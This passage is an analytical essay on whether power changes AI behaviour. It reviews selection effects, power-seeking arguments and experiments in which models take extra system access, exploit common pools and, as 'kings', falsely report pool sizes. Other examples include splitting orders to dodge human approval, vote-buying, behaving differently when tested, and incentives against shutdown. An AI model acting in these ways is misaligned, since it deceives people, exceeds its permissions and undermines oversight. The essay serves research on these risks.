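Experiments that assign power at random come closer to the AI's situation, because some of their participants would probably not have sought power. But even an exact measure of how power affects reluctant people would apply to an AI only if the same causes were at work in the AI.

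### Would the same causes operate in an AI?

Suppose a company tells an AI purchasing agent to shorten delivery times. While the agent can only recommend suppliers, a human checks every order. Once it can sign contracts, it can also split a large order into several that are too small to need human approval. Its goal has not changed, but it can now serve that goal by breaking a rule. This opportunity effect does not depend on human psychology.

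It is less clear that the agent is corrupt, since corruption means using power for personal gain and the agent has no money of its own. The closest equivalent is breaking the norms of its role to do better at its own goal. Someone else may also gain, as when an AI with no interest in power loyally serves a corrupt official. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who is asking.

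Findings that power changes people's dispositions apply to an AI only if whatever causes the change in people also exists in the AI. Some of the human causes are bodily. In the Swiss experiment, for example, power had a larger effect on people with more testosterone, and an AI has no hormones. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argues that revolutionaries become corrupt without planning to because ancestors who did the same left more descendants; an AI has no such ancestors.

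Social causes are more plausible. People flatter those in power and hide bad news from them, and a language model also responds to what people write to it. Flattery could therefore affect an AI's behaviour during a conversation, or for longer if the system keeps notes. But unlike a human official, a typical language model does not learn permanently from use. Unless the developer trains it further, it starts a new conversation after a year in charge in the same state as on its first day.

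An AI could also have learned from human writing how powerful people behave. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six language models roles of unequal status, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk to each other. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than those below them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. First-person plural words made up 3.7% of its words in high-status roles and 2.9% in low-status ones, while first-person singular words made up 1.7% and 2.3%. Two of the smaller models showed no such difference.

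All six models were also more persuasive in the higher-status role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation".

This makes it plausible that models have learned how rank affects speech, but saying "we" is not a form of corruption. Human writing describes both honest judges and corrupt kings, so we can't tell from it alone which of them a model will imitate.

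In an early prison simulation, described in *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), one language model played a guard and another played a prisoner. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that antisocial behaviour appeared as soon as the models had their roles. But the models were probably trained on many accounts of the Stanford prison experiment, so they may simply have been continuing a familiar story.

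Models also miss distinctions that matter to people. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people think it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the tested models rated the two about equally. The models seemed to respond more to the similar wording than to the difference in meaning. A psychological effect of power on people is therefore weak evidence for the same effect in a model, even if the model talks like a person.

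### Selection without self-selection

Selection can shape an AI even if it never wanted a role. During training, behaviour that earns high scores becomes more common. The developer then releases one of several trained models, and customers give wider permissions to the systems that get results. If taking control of files, budgets or other programs helps a system perform well, each of these steps may favour systems that do it.

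Suppose one in five trained models habitually takes more access than its task requires, and the extra access helps it finish its work. On a performance test, ordinary models score between 60 and 80 and access-taking models score between 70 and 90, with every score in each range equally likely. The developer trains several models and releases the one with the highest score.

| Models trained | Chance that the released model takes extra access |
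|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 90% |

Each model has a 10% chance of being an access-taking model that scores above 80, which no ordinary model can do. With five models, the chance of at least one such model is 41%. An access-taking model has a further 12% chance of winning with a lower score. Nobody in this example wanted a model that takes control, and no model tried to get itself released.

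Selection can also work the other way. If the developer notices the extra access and deducts 20 points for it, the chance with five models falls to about 2%. The direction of selection depends on whether taking control raises or lowers the score that developers and customers actually use.

The evidence on this is mixed. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which usually helps with difficult tasks. PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* describes experiments in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was significantly less generous than its GPT-4o, and models from Google, DeepSeek and other developers showed the same pattern. Choosing models for their ability could therefore also make them less generous, although keeping more for oneself is different from taking control.

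In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), researchers told models how much weight to give to other players' gains and made one the leader of a group that had to keep a port running. Groups survived less often when the leader gave more weight to others' gains. Self-interested leaders urged everyone else to spend on the port while collecting points for themselves. A customer who judged leaders only by whether the port survived would have kept the selfish ones.

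Selection by vote had a better result in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). Language-model candidates proposed policies for managing a shared resource, and language-model voters most often elected those that aimed to maximise the group's reward. The voters could read the policies before choosing, whereas a customer may see only the results.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to favour selfishness more generally. In *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he argues that competition will be intense because people will let AI systems do nearly everything and new versions will appear constantly. He also argues that the mechanisms that made some animals altruistic do not apply to AI and may backfire. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection can be more or less like Darwinian evolution, and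 that drives for dominance and self-preservation do not follow from selection alone. This seems right, since dog breeders often select for gentleness. But breeders can see whether a dog bites, while developers may find it harder to see why a model behaves well.

According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, two models can behave almost identically in training for different reasons and then behave very differently in use. One might leave a budget alone because it respects limits, and another because it expects to be checked. Training rewards both equally, and the difference appears only when one of them controls a budget that nobody checks. The post also warns that this way of predicting motives leaves out how an AI might change its own goals by reflecting on them.

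If systems keep learning after release, selection continues too, a complication that a reader raises in the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. An AI in office could then get worse because its users reward results, much as a politician might. We could describe this as selection among successive versions or as a change in the disposition of a single AI, depending on what we count as one AI.

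### Does an AI that never asked for power still want it?

An AI that receives power without seeking it might still have been ready to seek it. In that case, the relevant effect would be the one power has on those who seek it. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems with goals will tend to seek power, whatever those goals are.

Money, information and continued existence are useful for almost any purpose, whether curing a disease or making paperclips. An agent that chooses effective means to its ends will therefore tend to pursue these things, unless it also cares about something that counts against doing so. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attributes this idea mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

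Tarsney makes part of this argument precise by treating power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Suppose one door lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another leads only to C. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that it will choose the first door. It is biased towards having more options, even if it doesn't value options for their own sake.

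But we can't always say which of two positions gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first position, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome, compared with an 83% chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 50% chance of getting that outcome instead of 33%.

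Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. The argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, since that would let them get whatever they want. It is much less predictive for an AI that manages a budget among many other people and systems. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and allows that developers may give them values that make them avoid power.

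The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that random desires only bias an agent towards some choices and guarantee nothing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that some incentives do not depend on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely by definition. But the paper concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength.

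Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would also have to show that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds that the main arguments do not establish this.

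This is a strong reply to the argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out ordinary ambition. Most people who would never rob a bank would accept a promotion. Similarly, an AI that will not take over a country might still use a modest role to get a slightly larger one, which would be enough to make it a power seeker in the relevant sense.

Current models seem to take extra power only rarely. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of maintaining a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks in total. Taking extra power could help with the tasks but was never necessary. For instance, a model asked to set up remote access could also have added a key that would let it back in later. Language models judged the records, and after correction for their errors, the estimated rate of taking extra power ranged from 0 to about 5% across the seven models. The judges caught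 every case in which researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power, so the low rates are not due to an inability to detect it. However, the tasks were short maintenance jobs in which there was little power to gain.

### Running one model with and without power

Researchers can come very close to observing the same AI with and without power at once, which they can't do with an official. They can make two identical copies of a model, give power to only one, and compare what the copies do. The copies have the same training and tendencies, so the selection effect is zero, and researchers can observe both potential outcomes, Y1 and Y0. Because a model's answers are partly random, researchers run each copy many times and compare the averages.

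Copies also make it easier to study power-seekers separately. Researchers could ask one copy whether it would like to be in charge and give the role to another, so that the question cannot influence how the second copy behaves. To test whether power changes a model's disposition, they could take the power away mid-conversation and see whether the model behaves differently from a copy that never had any.

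Comparing copies of a released model, some given power and some not, would show only what power adds to the model's behaviour. Selection could still have affected which models were released, for example if developers chose those that were best at taking control. To measure that effect, researchers would also have to test the models that the developers rejected.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well because of this, the experiment will underestimate how badly it would behave with real authority. Azarm and colleagues made their computer system realistic and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed the test, but a model can notice without writing it down.

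Another difficulty is that the student leaders in the Swiss experiments played for real money, while a model playing such a game wins only a number in a text. The model may play greedily because nobody can be hurt, or generously because it has nothing to gain, and we could infer little from either choice about how it would manage a real pension fund.

### Citizens, bosses and kings

The clearest experiment of this kind is in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money from the pool, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

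In the equal version, all four copies are citizens, who choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another, one copy is a boss, who has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the three workers took. In a third, one copy is a king, who also chooses last but can take everything the three peasants leave.

Borah tested 11 models, five times in each version. The share of groups that survived all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in equal groups, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool.

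A group's survival depends on all its members, so the behaviour of the copy in power is more informative. An equal share of what the group can safely take is an eighth of the pool, or $15 when the pool is full. This table gives the percentage of decisions in which a citizen, boss or king took more than an equal share, and the percentage of groups that survived, for six of the models.

| Model | Citizen took more | Boss took more | King took more | Survived, equal | Survived, boss | Survived, king |
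|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 84% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| o3 | 9% | 25% | 56% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Every model exceeded its share more often as a boss or king than as a citizen, although for GPT-4o the difference between citizen and boss was negligible. No model had asked for its role, and the instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. In this game, power changed these models' behaviour without any self-selection.

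The boss cannot take more than a citizen can, so a higher limit can't explain why GPT-5 exceeded its share 8% of the time as a citizen and every time as a boss. The reward for taking is also the same in every role. Each $3 that a player takes adds $1 to its earnings but reduces everyone's share of the pool by 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents in that round and the other three lose 75 cents each. However, the boss knows what the others have taken, which lets it take everything they have left safely available. That information gives GPT-5 a new opportunity, so the result isn't clear evidence that its disposition changed.

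The kings' behavior is harder to interpret because many of them cut off their own earnings. Suppose that each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. A king that takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns $20 and keeps the pool full for the next round, so it earns $240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96% of what was left and ended every game in the first round. An opportunity effect should make an agent better at getting what it wants, but being king made these agents worse at it.

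These models knew which strategy was better. When Borah asked them in a quiz to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over time, each of the six answered correctly at least 92% of the time. The gap between their quiz answers and their play in the game suggests that sensible answers are weak evidence of what a model will do with power. Thorstad cites evidence of this kind, GPT-4o's sensible answers to moral questions, as a reason to doubt that advanced models will pursue badly specified goals regardless of the consequences.

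The bosses played by GPT-5 are better evidence of exploitation than these self-defeating kings. They always took more than an equal share, but their groups always survived, so they profited from the workers' restraint without destroying the pool. When GPT-5 played king, its peasants also took too much in 64% of their decisions, and many reasoned that restraint was futile under a king with no limit. Those groups therefore collapsed partly because of how the peasants responded to the king's power, and not only because of the king's own taking.

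Borah checked whether the word "king" had prompted the models to play a greedy character. With neutral names such as "Agent D", GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything, and GPT-4o still kept its groups alive. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that these two models imitate kings they have read about. They could still have learned from human writing how people treat those who can't stop them.

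Kings played by the six models in the table announced a false figure for the pool in 108 of the 115 rounds in which they could. Most understated it, which encourages peasants to take less. Citizens couldn't make such an announcement, so we can't tell whether power made the models more willing to deceive or only gave them a way to do it.

Borah also had people classify samples of the models' written reasoning. For GPT-5, 80% of the samples showed concern for the group when it was a boss, 25% when it was a king and none when it was a king who could lie. This is weak evidence of a change in outlook, because there were only about ten samples for each role and the reasoning a model writes may not be what determined its choice. A model with constant values would also have different things to write about if its options changed.

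The models differed as much as people do. In the first round, o3's kings took $12.60 on average, GPT-4o's $17.40, GPT-5's $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. The 19 human kings in the original version of the game took $18.16 on average, but they played only one round, so they had less reason than the models to leave anything for later.

Borah ran each model five times with a setting that makes it nearly always give its most likely answer, which is closer to asking one person the same question five times than to asking five people. The experiment is best seen as a study of 11 subjects, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. Eleven subjects are enough to show that a model can behave well among equals and badly in charge, but too few to estimate how often AI systems in general would do so.

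### Paid managers and simulated governments

Two other experiments from 2026 gave models more realistic authority, but they provide less evidence about how power affects its holder. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models contributed to a common fund. One model was the manager and could reward or fine the others, and the group held an election every five rounds.

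When the position was unpaid, only two of the six models tested offered each other private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 20 offers per 100 turns and Alibaba's Qwen Plus made 12. When the manager received a salary of five tokens a round, five of the six did so:

| Model | Offers per 100 turns, no salary | Offers per 100 turns, salary |
|---|---|---|
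| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

This result is a small-scale example of what we would expect if AI systems seek power when it serves their goals. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own earnings, and most began to bargain for the manager's role once it paid. GPT-4o never did, so not every model seeks a position that would serve its goal. A model that seems to have no ambition in an unpaid role may behave differently in a paid one.

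The counts of offers include candidates as well as managers, so they are not evidence that holding the position changed anyone. Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times and did not report how much the results varied, which makes the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru had models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three invented systems of government. Another language model judged whether any part of each simulation contained serious misconduct, such as abuse of authority. These are the percentages of simulations with at least one such case for two of the six models:

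| System of government | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Communist" | 75% | 10% |
| "Socialist" | 30% | 0% |
| "Federal" | 42% | 60% |

The labels refer to simplified scenarios, not to real countries. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that nearly always misbehave. The table supports a weaker claim. GPT-5-mini and Claude both did best in the "socialist" scenario, where authority was spread out and oversight was collective, but GPT-5-mini did worst in the "communist" one and Claude in the "federal" one. Judging by the rates, each cell also seems to cover only about ten simulations. One version of a Qwen model committed serious misconduct in every simulation under all three systems.

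All the institutions in these simulations had formal authority. There was no comparison group of the same models in roles without authority, so nobody can tell how much of the misconduct came from power and how much the models would have committed anyway.
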